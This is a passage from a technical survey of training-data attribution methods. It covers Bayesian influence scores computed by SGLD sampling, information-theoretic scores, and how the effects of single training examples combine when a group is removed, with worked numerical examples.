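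Later researchers don't all use the full distribution as the target. Vary and colleagues define the target as the expected output over seeds and treat the remaining variation as noise to average away. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) groups the distributional framework with other work that defines the target before approximating it, but considers a case the framework doesn't cover. Some systems influence the data they will learn from next. For example, a recommender's suggestions determine which clicks it observes. Removing one early example can then change the later data as well as the model. Distributional attribution compares training runs on two fixed datasets, but in such a system the second dataset isn't fixed in advance.

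## What does a Bayesian treatment add?

Estimating the distribution of trained models over seeds takes many training runs, because nobody has a formula for it. Bayesian statistics works with a different distribution over models that does have a formula. It starts from a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses which parameters are plausible before anyone sees the data. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, as is usual for classifiers and language models, the data turn the prior into the posterior

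$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto \varphi(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\theta)\Big).$$

The posterior describes which parameters are plausible given the data, and this can differ from the distribution of parameters that training reaches across seeds. Suppose we fit a single value to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss. Training to convergence gives 4 with every seed, so the seed distribution has no spread. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

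Neural networks can have a further mismatch. The posterior divides its probability among basins according to their depth and width, but the share of runs that end in each basin depends on where the initial weights fall and what path training takes. A basin with 90% of the posterior probability could attract 30% of the runs. The learning rate and the number of epochs affect the seed distribution and don't appear in the posterior at all. (The noise measurements by Nguyen and colleagues came from retrained models, although their title calls the approach Bayesian.)

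### From an example's weight to a covariance

The formula shows exactly how the posterior responds to a change in the data. Give each example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 normally and 0 after removal:

$$p_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\,\varphi(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)\Big),$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating both the exponential and $Z$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_w}{\partial w_i} = -\big(L_i(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L_i]\big)\, p_w(\theta).$$

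Raising an example's weight takes probability away from parameters that fit it worse than average. Multiplying by the measurement and integrating over all parameters gives the Bayesian influence function:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[m_q]}{\partial w_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, m_q).$$

Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of removal is the covariance without the minus sign. If the measurement is the query's loss, a positive covariance means that parameters that fit the example badly also tend to fit the query badly, so the example was helping. Kreer and colleagues note that statisticians had already used this identity under the name "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife".

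To check this on the five numbers, we can write the parameter as $\theta = 4 + u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1/5. The loss on the 10 is $\tfrac12(6-u)^2 = 18 - 6u + \tfrac12 u^2$. Since $u$ has a symmetric distribution, it is uncorrelated with $u^2$, and the covariance between the loss and $\theta$ is $-6 \times \tfrac15 = -1.2$. This equals the classical estimate, so it differs from the true shift of −1.5 by the same amount.

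The agreement is general for a one-parameter bell curve when the loss and the measurement are nearly straight lines over its width. If the average loss has curvature $H$, the posterior variance is $1/(nH)$, and the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, m_q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla m_q \, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i.$$

The posterior variance has replaced the inverse Hessian.

When both functions are curved, the covariance contains extra terms. Suppose the measurement is half the squared error on a query with the value 5. The influence function then predicts a rise of 1.20 after the 10 is removed, and the covariance is 1.22, but the posterior average actually rises by 2.65. The extra terms, which are why Kreer and colleagues call their method a higher-order generalisation, describe the shape of the losses. The score is still a first derivative in the example's weight. A group's score is also still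 the sum of its members' scores, because the covariance with a sum of losses is the sum of the covariances.

### Sampling around one trained model

Sampling the full posterior of a large network is generally intractable, and a developer usually cares about one trained model $\hat\theta$ anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a bell curve centered on that model:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i L_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

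The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the distribution favours parameters near $\hat\theta$. For losses that can't be negative, this distribution exists even where the loss surface is flat or curves downwards, so the covariance is defined at points where the Hessian has no inverse.

To draw samples from it, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with a spring and added noise:

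$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla L_i(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \hat\theta)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size and $\xi_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is 1 for the distribution above, and a smaller value gives the data less weight. At every step, the algorithm records the loss on each candidate training example and each query. After several hundred steps, it computes the covariances of these losses and uses them as the scores.

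The sampler does not need to invert a Hessian because its samples spread far from $\hat\theta$ in flat directions and stay close to it in steep ones. In the Gaussian case with $\beta = 1$, the samples' covariance is $(nH + \gamma I)^{-1}$, the inverse matrix used in a damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

### How well the local scores predict retraining

Kreer and colleagues compared their scores with the results of retraining two small models. One was a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, which they retrained on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian scores performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading influence-function method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. They were slightly better on small candidate sets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods beat single-model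 TRAK and plain gradient dot products.

However, the paper's LDS formula correlates predictions with outcomes across queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across training subsets for each query. A method can score well under the paper's formula just by predicting which images are hard for every model. The results also varied a lot between the five seeds, even though the two methods agreed closely within each seed. Noise in the retrained models could explain this.

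The other model was Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. After a wide search over sampler settings, the best LDS for the Bayesian scores was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient dot products. Kreer and colleagues think the sampler caused the lower result and expect the Bayesian scores to catch up with better settings, but they haven't shown this yet.

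Sampling error is a problem even when the sampler works. The ResNet-9 scores came from 400 SGLD draws. If those draws were independent, an estimated correlation near zero would have a standard error of 0.05. Successive SGLD draws are not independent, so the error is probably larger, and only fairly strong relationships between an example and a query can be detected.

The evidence for larger models comes from checking, without retraining, that the results look sensible. On the image classifier Inception-v1, the method chose the same top training image as EK-FAC for three of the four displayed queries. On Pythia-2.8B, it linked words to their translations, such as "She" to "elle".

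Neither method is always faster. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the ResNet-9. On the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian. But EK-FAC can reuse that fit for later queries. The timed Bayesian runs may also have been too short. Each of their four chains took 500 steps, while plain SGLD with the same settings needs about 1,300 steps for the effect of its starting point to fade in a flat direction.

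The Bayesian method also needs a forward pass over every candidate example at every draw. With 2,000 draws, scoring a whole training set would take about as much computation as 670 epochs of training, assuming a forward pass takes a third of the computation of a training step. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters as the current limits. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since used SGLD around a trained Gemma 2 9B, but it estimated a related quantity rather than influence scores.

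### Scoring a set by the uncertainty it resolves

The Bayesian influence function concerns the average of the measurement, but one can also study how uncertain the posterior is. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of examples by its information loss, which is how much the entropy of the model's output on the query rises when the set is removed. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

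A trained network gives one definite output per query, so there is no entropy to compute. Tailor and colleagues replace the network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. They take the similarity of two inputs to be the dot product of the network's output gradients, $k(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$. Two inputs are similar if the same changes in the parameters move the output on both. After learning from a set $S$, the variance at the query is

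$$v(S) = k_{**} - k_{S*}^\top (K_S + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_{S*},$$

where $k_{**}$ is the variance before any data, $k_{S*}$ lists the similarities between the examples and the query, $K_S$ contains the similarities among the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. The information loss for a set $S$ is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v(D \setminus S)}{v(D)}.$$

Because the formula contains no labels, a mislabelled image gets no extra credit for being surprising, but the score also doesn't show whether an example pushed the prediction towards the right answer or away from it.

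### Varied sets and near-copies

The matrix $K_S$ lets the score discount copies. Suppose a training set contains image A, an exact copy of A, and an image B unrelated to A. The similarity to the query is 0.7 for A and its copy and 0.6 for B. Each image has similarity 1 with itself, as does the query, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. An additive method that ranks images by their similarity to the query picks A and its copy as the top two. But once the model has learned from A, the copy's remaining covariance with the query falls from 0.7 to 0.06, while B's stays at 0.6.

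| Pair | Uncertainty resolved by learning from the pair alone | Uncertainty added by removing the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 0.31 nats | 0.59 nats |
| A and B | 0.74 nats | 0.49 nats |

The middle column is the information gain, a second score that Tailor and colleagues use because it doesn't require conditioning on nearly the whole dataset. It clearly favours the varied pair. Information loss favours A and its copy here, because removing A and B leaves the copy, which still provides A's information.

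Finding the best set to remove is also hard. A greedy search removes the best single image at each step. It starts with B, because removing one copy alone adds only 0.05 nats. It then removes one copy and misses the more damaging pair.

Tailor and colleagues justify the switch to information gain by proving that the two scores agree when $\sigma^2$ is large. In that limit, both approach

$$\frac{1}{2k_{**}\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S} k_{i*}^2,$$

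which simply adds up the examples' separate contributions. The preference for variety disappears exactly where the proof applies. In the example, even information gain prefers the two copies once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 5.5. How strongly the method favours varied sets therefore depends on a noise level that the analyst sets.

They also say that information gain has diminishing returns, which would guarantee that a greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible gain. But information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns. For example, a record of a thermometer's error gives no information about today's temperature on its own, but becomes useful once someone also has the thermometer's reading.

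### What the information scores found

In one experiment, Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern and a false label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 per class, so they knew which images caused the model's mistakes. Information loss ranked all 50 relevant images in its top 50, and information gain found 97.4% of them. EK-FAC found 5.8% and single-model TRAK 0.9%. But simple similarity in the network's last hidden layer found 98.5%, so any method that detects the shared pattern can score well on this test.

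Choosing a small training set is a better test of variety. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3% accuracy when the images were selected using information gain, 30.8% when they were selected at random, and 23.2% when they were selected using EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's deficit came from an uneven mix of classes, but information gain still did better when the classes were balanced. Information loss, which is designed for removing examples, did much worse than information gain here, as expected.

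They also removed the highest-ranked images for a query and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. On CIFAR-10, removing the images chosen by the information scores flipped the most correct predictions, and TRAK's choices flipped nearly as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, the information scores did best by a clear margin. For a BERT model on a text task, EK-FAC did better when few examples were removed. Tailor and colleagues tuned $\sigma^2$ on held-out data over a range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$, which may have given their methods an advantage over baselines with standard settings.

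### Is the posterior a good stand-in for training?

Kreer and colleagues expect their scores to predict the results of retraining if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference. They cite earlier work in support of this hypothesis but don't test it directly. The scores' agreement with retraining on CIFAR-10 is indirect evidence at best, since EK-FAC did about as well without sampling a posterior.

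The analyst also has to choose the posterior. For the ResNet-9, Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 200, so the 47,500 training images together counted for about as much as 200 images normally would. They set the spring constant to 10,000. In the bell-curve approximation, a direction in which the average loss has curvature $h$ then has variance $1/(200h + 10{,}000)$. The data and the spring contribute equally to the denominator at $h = 50$, and in much flatter directions the score is little more than a gradient dot product.

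On CIFAR-10, the LDS varied little over a wide range of settings, provided that the sampler had stabilized first, but it was much more sensitive to them on Pythia-14M. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling to estimate how flat the loss is around a solution, and its estimates changed by orders of magnitude with the spring constant and step size. These settings may also affect whether an example appears to help. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that a coarse posterior groups both as fruit, while a finer one has to distinguish them.

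SGLD is also not guaranteed to sample the chosen distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that even linear networks with several layers break this limit. In their tests on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, the samplers still recovered useful information about the loss surface near a solution.

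Even perfect local samples would leave out other basins. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the covariance for a posterior with two separate regions, $U$ and $V$, into an average within the regions and a term between them:

$$\pi_U \pi_V\, (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{q,U} - \mu_{q,V}).$$

Here $\pi$ is each region's share of the probability, and $\mu$ is the average loss on the example or the query in that region. Suppose the shares are equal, and the average loss is higher in $U$ than in $V$ by 0.4 on the example and 0.5 on the query. Removing the example raises $U$'s share by about 0.1 and the query's average loss by 0.05. The Boltzmann derivation of influence functions assumes that such shifts do not occur. The full posterior includes them, but a sampler tied to one model in $V$ draws no models from $U$. Neither version shows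 how removing the example would change the share of training runs that end in $U$.

### The case for asking a nearby question

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can accept all this and still prefer the local posterior, because it is well defined at any point in training, even where the classical influence function's assumptions fail. They would rather have a definite answer to a related question than an unreliable answer to the original one. Kreer and colleagues add that better sampling would improve their estimate, whereas more data would not remove the structural error in EK-FAC.

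Lee, Smith and colleagues give some evidence that the related question can be informative. They trained a two-layer linear network to learn the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The Bayesian scores changed over training in a similar way to the effects measured by leave-one-out retraining.

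This defence works against the undamped influence function, but a damped Gauss–Newton version also has a definite value, and the expected effect over seeds was always well defined, though measuring it takes a lot of compute. The Bayesian score's advantages are that it depends on more of the loss surface than the curvature at one point and works with any differentiable architecture. The score has a definite meaning only if the researcher reports the checkpoint, the spring constant and the temperature with it.

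*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the local score in a way that relies less on the posterior resembling training. It compares an original training response with a rewritten one, using the same checkpoint, posterior and draws for both, to see which is more strongly tied to the target loss. It treats each result as a comparison at that checkpoint and does not assume that the posterior predicts what a retrained model would do.

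## Do the effects of single examples add up when a group is removed?

Most attribution methods predict the effect of deleting a thousand documents by adding up a thousand separate scores. Influence functions, linear datamodels, MAGIC and the Bayesian covariance all work this way. The total can be wrong even if every score is exactly right, because the effect of removing one document may depend on which others remain.

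The interaction of a group $G$ is the part of its effect that the sum leaves out. If $\Delta(G)$ is the group effect and $\Delta(i)$ is the leave-one-out effect of member $i$, then

$$I(G) = \Delta(G) - \sum_{i \in G} \Delta(i).$$

Its sign separates two kinds of group. Suppose the measurement is a loss that is 0 when the model can answer a question and 1 when it can't, and that two documents bear on the answer:

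| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call the first pair redundant and the second complementary. The sum understates the damage from removing a redundant pair and overstates it for a complementary one. These errors reverse when someone adds the pair to a training set that has neither document. The first of two redundant documents then provides the whole benefit, so summing their separate benefits gives too high a total.

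Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. For a pair, the experimenter needs four averages over seeds: with both documents, without A, without B and without either. For a group of ten, the full-data average enters the formula nine times, so any error in it is multiplied by nine. Unless that average is very precise, training noise can easily look like an interaction.

### The mean of ten numbers

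If $k$ of ten numbers each lie 1 above the mean, the deviations of the other $10-k$ must add up to $-k$, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Removing the $k$ numbers therefore lowers the mean by $k/(10-k)$, while the influence-function estimate of the fall is $k/10$.

| Numbers removed | Influence-function estimate | Sum of separate removals | Actual fall in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
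| 2 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 9.000 |

For five numbers, the estimate is half the true fall in the mean. Part of the shortfall arises because the influence function slightly understates the effect of each separate removal, giving a total of 0.500 instead of 0.556. The rest comes from interaction between the removals. If we remove the five numbers one at a time, the mean falls by 0.111, 0.139, 0.179, 0.238 and 0.333. The falls grow because each removal leaves fewer numbers in the mean, so each one has more weight, and also moves the mean further from the numbers still to be removed.

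For groups of equal size, the estimate is too small by the same factor, so it still ranks them correctly. It can rank groups of different sizes in the wrong order. For example, removing a single number that is 6 above the mean has an estimated effect of 0.6 and a true effect of 0.667. The influence function therefore ranks that number above the group of five, although removing the five moves the mean further.

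### How leverage makes examples amplify or cancel one another

The mean is the simplest case of linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the general case in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. An example's leverage $h_{ii}$ is how far its fitted value moves when its label moves by 1, and the exact effect of removing the example is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_{ii}$. In the mean of ten numbers, every leverage is 0.1, so an estimate of 0.100 becomes 0.111. The correction is largest for examples with unusual inputs, so the influence function can fail to identify even the single most influential example.

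Interactions depend on the cross-leverage $h_{ij}$, which is how far the fitted value of example $j$ moves when the label of example $i$ moves by 1. If $r_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ minus its label, then removing $i$ changes the error on $j$ to

$$r_j + \frac{h_{ij}\, r_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

When the cross-leverage is zero, removing one example doesn't change the other's effect, so the two effects add up exactly. Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways the sum can differ from the effect of removing both examples when the cross-leverage isn't zero.

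Amplification is what happened in the mean. Its clearest case is a set of $c$ identical copies, for which Hu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With five copies and a leverage of 0.1 each, the ratio is 9, which matches 1.000 divided by 0.111. As $ch$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit, because the copies are then almost the only data that determine some part of the fit.

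Cancellation requires a model with more than one parameter. For example, the least-squares line through the five points (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −6) and (2, 4) is flat at height zero. We measure the line's height at $x = 0$. Removing the rightmost point lowers this height by 2, and removing the leftmost lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by only 1.67, less than removing the rightmost alone. This happens because removing the rightmost point tilts the line, raising it to 2 at the left end. The leftmost point is then below the line instead of above it and pulls the line down, so removing that point too raises the line at $x = 0$.

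Expecting a fall of 2.5 would be wrong even if both leave-one-out effects were exact. Hu and colleagues prove that picking the examples with the largest exact effects can miss the most influential pair. They also found that recomputing the scores after each removal led to more influential groups than using the original scores throughout. This was true for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, so the problem isn't limited to models with exact formulas.

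### Influence sums in convex models

In 2019, Koh and colleagues tried to make influence sums as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples for each dataset, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. In most groups, the examples were chosen because they shared a feature, lay close together or all had strong influence in the same direction. They then retrained the models without each group.

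The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 with the actual effects, but they were often much too small. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The loss curves upwards, which adds a positive amount to the effect whichever way the prediction moves, so a fall in the loss can be smaller than the straight-line estimate.

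Koh and colleagues explain the understatement with a Newton step, an approximation that takes into account how removing the group changes the curvature. If $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss, $H_G$ is the group's share of it and $g_G$ is the sum of the group's gradients, the two estimates of the change in parameters are

$$\underbrace{H^{-1} g_G}_{\text{influence function}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{(H - H_G)^{-1} g_G}_{\text{Newton step}}.$$

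Each training example adds curvature to the loss, which limits how far the parameters move. Removing a group also removes its curvature. The influence function doesn't account for this, but the Newton step does, by replacing $H$ with $H - H_G$. For the mean of ten numbers, $H$ is 10 and $H_G$ is $k$, so the Newton step corrects the factor in the estimate from $k/10$ to $k/(10-k)$. The Newton step was also very accurate in most of the logistic regression experiments.

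The good ranking is harder to explain. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the influence sum and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups, and others in which the two were barely correlated. The correlations above 0.89 therefore hold for the real datasets and groups they tried, but aren't guaranteed for others. The hundredfold range of group sizes probably raised these correlations, since larger groups tend to have both larger sums and larger effects. When each group consisted of one crowdworker's contributions to a language dataset, the correlation was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86. Koh and colleagues used the sums for these groups to show that the number of examples a worker contributed didn't predict that worker's influence on test performance.

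More recent work suggests that much of the understatement came from ignoring each example's own leverage rather than from interaction between examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, used a similar design on five logistic regression tasks and removed 0.1 to 5% of the data. They corrected each example's score for its leverage before adding the scores up. The corrected sums closely matched the results of retraining, while the ordinary influence sums were usually too small.

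In the mean of ten numbers, by contrast, the same correction closes only a ninth of the gap for $k=5$. All ten numbers determine one parameter, so the cross-leverage between any two is as large as their own leverage. The models Rubinstein and Hopkins tested had between 512 and 3,294 input features, in one case more features than training examples. An example in such a model could have a leverage of 0.5, which doubles its effect, and almost no cross-leverage with most of the others. Their theorem limits the gap between the corrected sum and the Newton step. The limit grows with the square of the number of examples removed, roughly as the number of pairs does, and shrinks as the examples overlap less. Near-copies overlap heavily, so the theorem does little to rule out a large gap when a group of them is removed.

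### The terms that a linear datamodel drops

These formulas apply to regression. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give an exact description of interactions for any training procedure, including neural networks. They put each example in the training set independently with probability $p$ and average the measurement over seeds. Let $x_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is present and −1 if it is absent. Then any measurement is a sum with one term for every possible set of examples:

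$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f_S \prod_{i \in S} \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = 2p-1, \quad \sigma = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is a Fourier expansion. Each product other than the constant one averages to zero over random training sets, and no two products are correlated. Sets with one member give the first-order terms, and larger sets give the interactions. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear datamodel keeps exactly the constant and the first-order terms. Its coefficients are $\beta_i = 2\hat f_{\{i\}}/\sigma$, and its average squared error is the sum of $\hat f_S^2$ over all sets with two or more members.

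For example, suppose a model classifies a photograph correctly when at least two of three similar training images are present, and each is present half the time. The expansion is

$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac14\, x_1 x_2 x_3,$$

and the linear datamodel drops the last term.

| Images present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear datamodel | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

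The datamodel explains 75% of the variance over random training sets and gives each image a coefficient of 0.5. But when all three images are present, removing any one of them changes nothing, and removing any two makes the model fail.

Saunshi and colleagues also derive the average drop in the measurement when someone removes a group $G$ from a random training set:

$$p \sum_{i \in G} \beta_i \; - \sum_{S \subseteq G,\; |S| \ge 2} (-1)^{|S|} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|S|/2} \hat f_S.$$

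The first part is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by $p$ because each member was present in only a fraction $p$ of the training sets. The second part contains every interaction within the group. When $p$ is 0.9, the formula multiplies a pair's term by 9, a triple's by 27 and a ten-way term by about 59,000. Terms that hardly affect a random training set can therefore have a large effect when the whole group is removed.

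A larger majority shows how far apart the two parts can be. Now let there be 21 similar images, of which the model needs at least 11, and remove ten of them:

| Chance that each image is present | Sum of the ten average effects | Average effect of removing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00006 | 0.69 |

In the second row, about 19 of the images are usually present, so losing one almost never matters, but losing ten usually does. The group effect is about 12,000 times the sum of the single effects. Saunshi and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the group for majority-like functions. In the first row, the same function gives a sum larger than the group effect, so whether the sum is too large or too small depends on how much of the data the random training sets contain.

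### Interactions depend on the measurement

In the majority example, an answer is only right or wrong, and a smoother measurement can remove the interaction. Suppose a model's log-odds of the correct answer are 4 when ten images are present, and each image contributes 1. The probability of the correct answer is then 98.2%. Removing one image lowers it to 95.3%, so the effects of eight separate removals add up to a loss of about 24 percentage points. Removing all eight together lowers the log-odds to −4 and the probability to 1.8%, a loss of 96 points. The effects do add up exactly in log-odds, where removing one image subtracts 1 and removing all eight subtracts 8.

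Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why linear datamodels work so well, since researchers usually fit them to a margin rather than a probability. Someone who cares about the probability can add up the effects on the margin and then convert the total. This is exact here because the example assumes additive log-odds. A real network's margin may also have interactions, as it would if the network had to combine facts from two documents.

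### Random groups and chosen groups

Linear datamodels often predict the results of training on new random subsets accurately, even though the effects of single examples can be far from additive. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the size of the terms that a linear datamodel leaves out for 1,000 test images. For almost half of the images, these terms made up less than 10% of the average squared margin. This measure makes the fit look a little better than it is, because the average squared margin includes the square of the average margin. If an image's margin averages 10 with a variance of 1, a datamodel that always predicted 10 would have an error of only about 1% of the average squared margin. That may also be why the fit looked best for images that the models classified confidently.

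The larger reason is that the error is averaged over random subsets, which almost never leave out a whole group of related examples. If a dataset has ten near-copies of a photograph, a random half leaves out all ten about once in 1,024 draws. Randomly removing 1% of the data would remove all ten about once in $10^{20}$ draws. A datamodel can therefore have a low average error and still be completely wrong about what happens when a developer deliberately deletes every copy.

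A low average error on random subsets therefore guarantees very little about the error for a chosen group. Saunshi and colleagues' upper limit on the error for a group of size $|G|$ is $(1-p)^{-|G|/2}$ times the root-mean-square error on random subsets. With random halves ($p = 1/2$) and a group of 20 examples, that factor is 1,024. Real errors are probably far below this limit, which grows exponentially with group size. In the datamodels experiments, effects grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples removed, or more slowly.

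Experiments confirm that random groups cause little trouble for influence sums. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of 1% of CIFAR-10 from the training data of a ResNet-9. Plain influence sums ranked the groups accurately. When the researchers rescaled each group's sum by a single factor, computed from the curvature of the group's own losses, the predicted changes in loss had a median $R^2$ of 0.965, where 1 is perfect. For a logistic regression model with 30% of the data removed, the median was 0.891. The researchers compared these predictions with the proximal Bregman response (the adjustment of the trained model described earlier), so the results don't show whether the effects would add up after training from scratch.

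Choi and colleagues also split one of the random groups of MNIST images into two clusters and found that the clusters had opposite effects on several classes of digit. When members have opposing effects, the group as a whole probably changes the model less, which helps keep a first-order estimate accurate. This doesn't happen in a group whose members all change the model in the same direction.

### How large are interactions in deep networks?

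Heo and colleagues ran the most direct test for deep networks. They built groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch without each group, using six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. The rank correlation between the summed influence scores and the actual effects of removing each group was high on MNIST but close to zero in the hardest settings. Interactions between examples could cause a low correlation, but so could training noise or poor scores for single examples. When they added a term for pairs of examples, computed from the same gradients, the correlation improved in every setting, by up to 0.67, which noise can't explain. The term comes from the curvature of the test loss, so at least part of the interaction arises from the choice of measurement.

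The same researchers tested the effect of ignoring interactions when choosing data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 5% of about 270,000 instructions with the highest individual influence scores. Across seven tasks, these models averaged 57.3, compared with 63.0 for models trained on randomly chosen instructions. On a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 19%, compared with 47% for the randomly trained models. Adding a penalty for overlap between the chosen examples raised the average to 66.9, which suggests that the top-scoring examples were largely redundant. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the top-scoring images came from only a few digit classes.

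Interactions can be much larger when a task requires a model to combine facts. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, trained small transformers to carry out several arithmetic steps in a row. The training data came in 24 groups, and several groups taught the same step. Groups that taught one step could replace one another, while groups that taught different steps needed one another. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of many subsets of the groups and fitted datamodels to the results:

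| Datamodel | Error after 512 subsets | Error after 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| With interactions of any size | 0.188 | 0.071 |

(The entries are normalised squared errors on subsets that the datamodels had not seen.)

Doubling the number of subsets barely reduced the linear datamodel's error, so the error came mainly from the missing interactions, not a shortage of data. Including only interactions between pairs wasn't enough either. The linear datamodel also did badly when Heidari and colleagues chose which groups to remove. When they removed every group that taught one of the required steps, the linear datamodel's typical error in predicting the drop in performance was about twice that of the datamodel in the last row.

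They designed that task to have strong interactions, and the gap was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open-weight language model, on facts linking sports and music. The linear datamodel had an $R^2$ of 0.579 on unseen subsets, compared with 0.565 for a datamodel that allows only pairwise interactions and 0.668 for one that allows interactions of any size. These figures varied by 0.05 to 0.11 between splits of the data, so the improvement is plausible but not large compared with the uncertainty. On ordinary news classification, the best datamodel with interactions was only slightly more accurate than the linear one. But that test compared each group's average contribution over many subsets, which averages out most of the interactions.

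## Can interactions be estimated without retraining on every group?

A dataset of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and roughly $10^{301}$ subsets. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of images, and retraining once without each pair would take about 670 years on the processor that takes ten days to do the same for single images. Nobody can measure this many interactions one by one, so every method must make assumptions about them. Gradient-based estimates assume that the slopes and curvatures at the trained model determine what happens when examples are removed. Fitted datamodels assume that the interactions follow a pattern simple enough to learn from a limited number of retrained models.

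### Adding curvature to the influence function

Removing a group of training examples changes the model's parameters, which changes the measurement. The influence function treats both relationships as linear, so a researcher can add nonlinear terms to either one.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add it to the shift in the parameters. Their correction is easiest to understand by expanding the Newton step, which accounts for the curvature that a group takes away with it:

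$$(H - H_G)^{-1} g_G = H^{-1} g_G + H^{-1} H_G H^{-1} g_G + \cdots$$

The first term is the ordinary influence sum. Since $H_G$ and $g_G$ are both sums over the group, the second term multiplies every member's curvature by every member's gradient, so it includes interactions between pairs. Basu and colleagues also stop at second order, but they raise the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. For the mean of ten numbers with five removed, the two terms above give 0.75, while the reweighted version gives the exact answer, 1.000.

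Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift and add curvature to the measurement. Let $H$ now be the Hessian of the average training loss, $H_m$ the Hessian of the measurement, and $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L_i$, so that removing example $i$ shifts the parameters by about $u_i/n$. Their estimate of the group effect is

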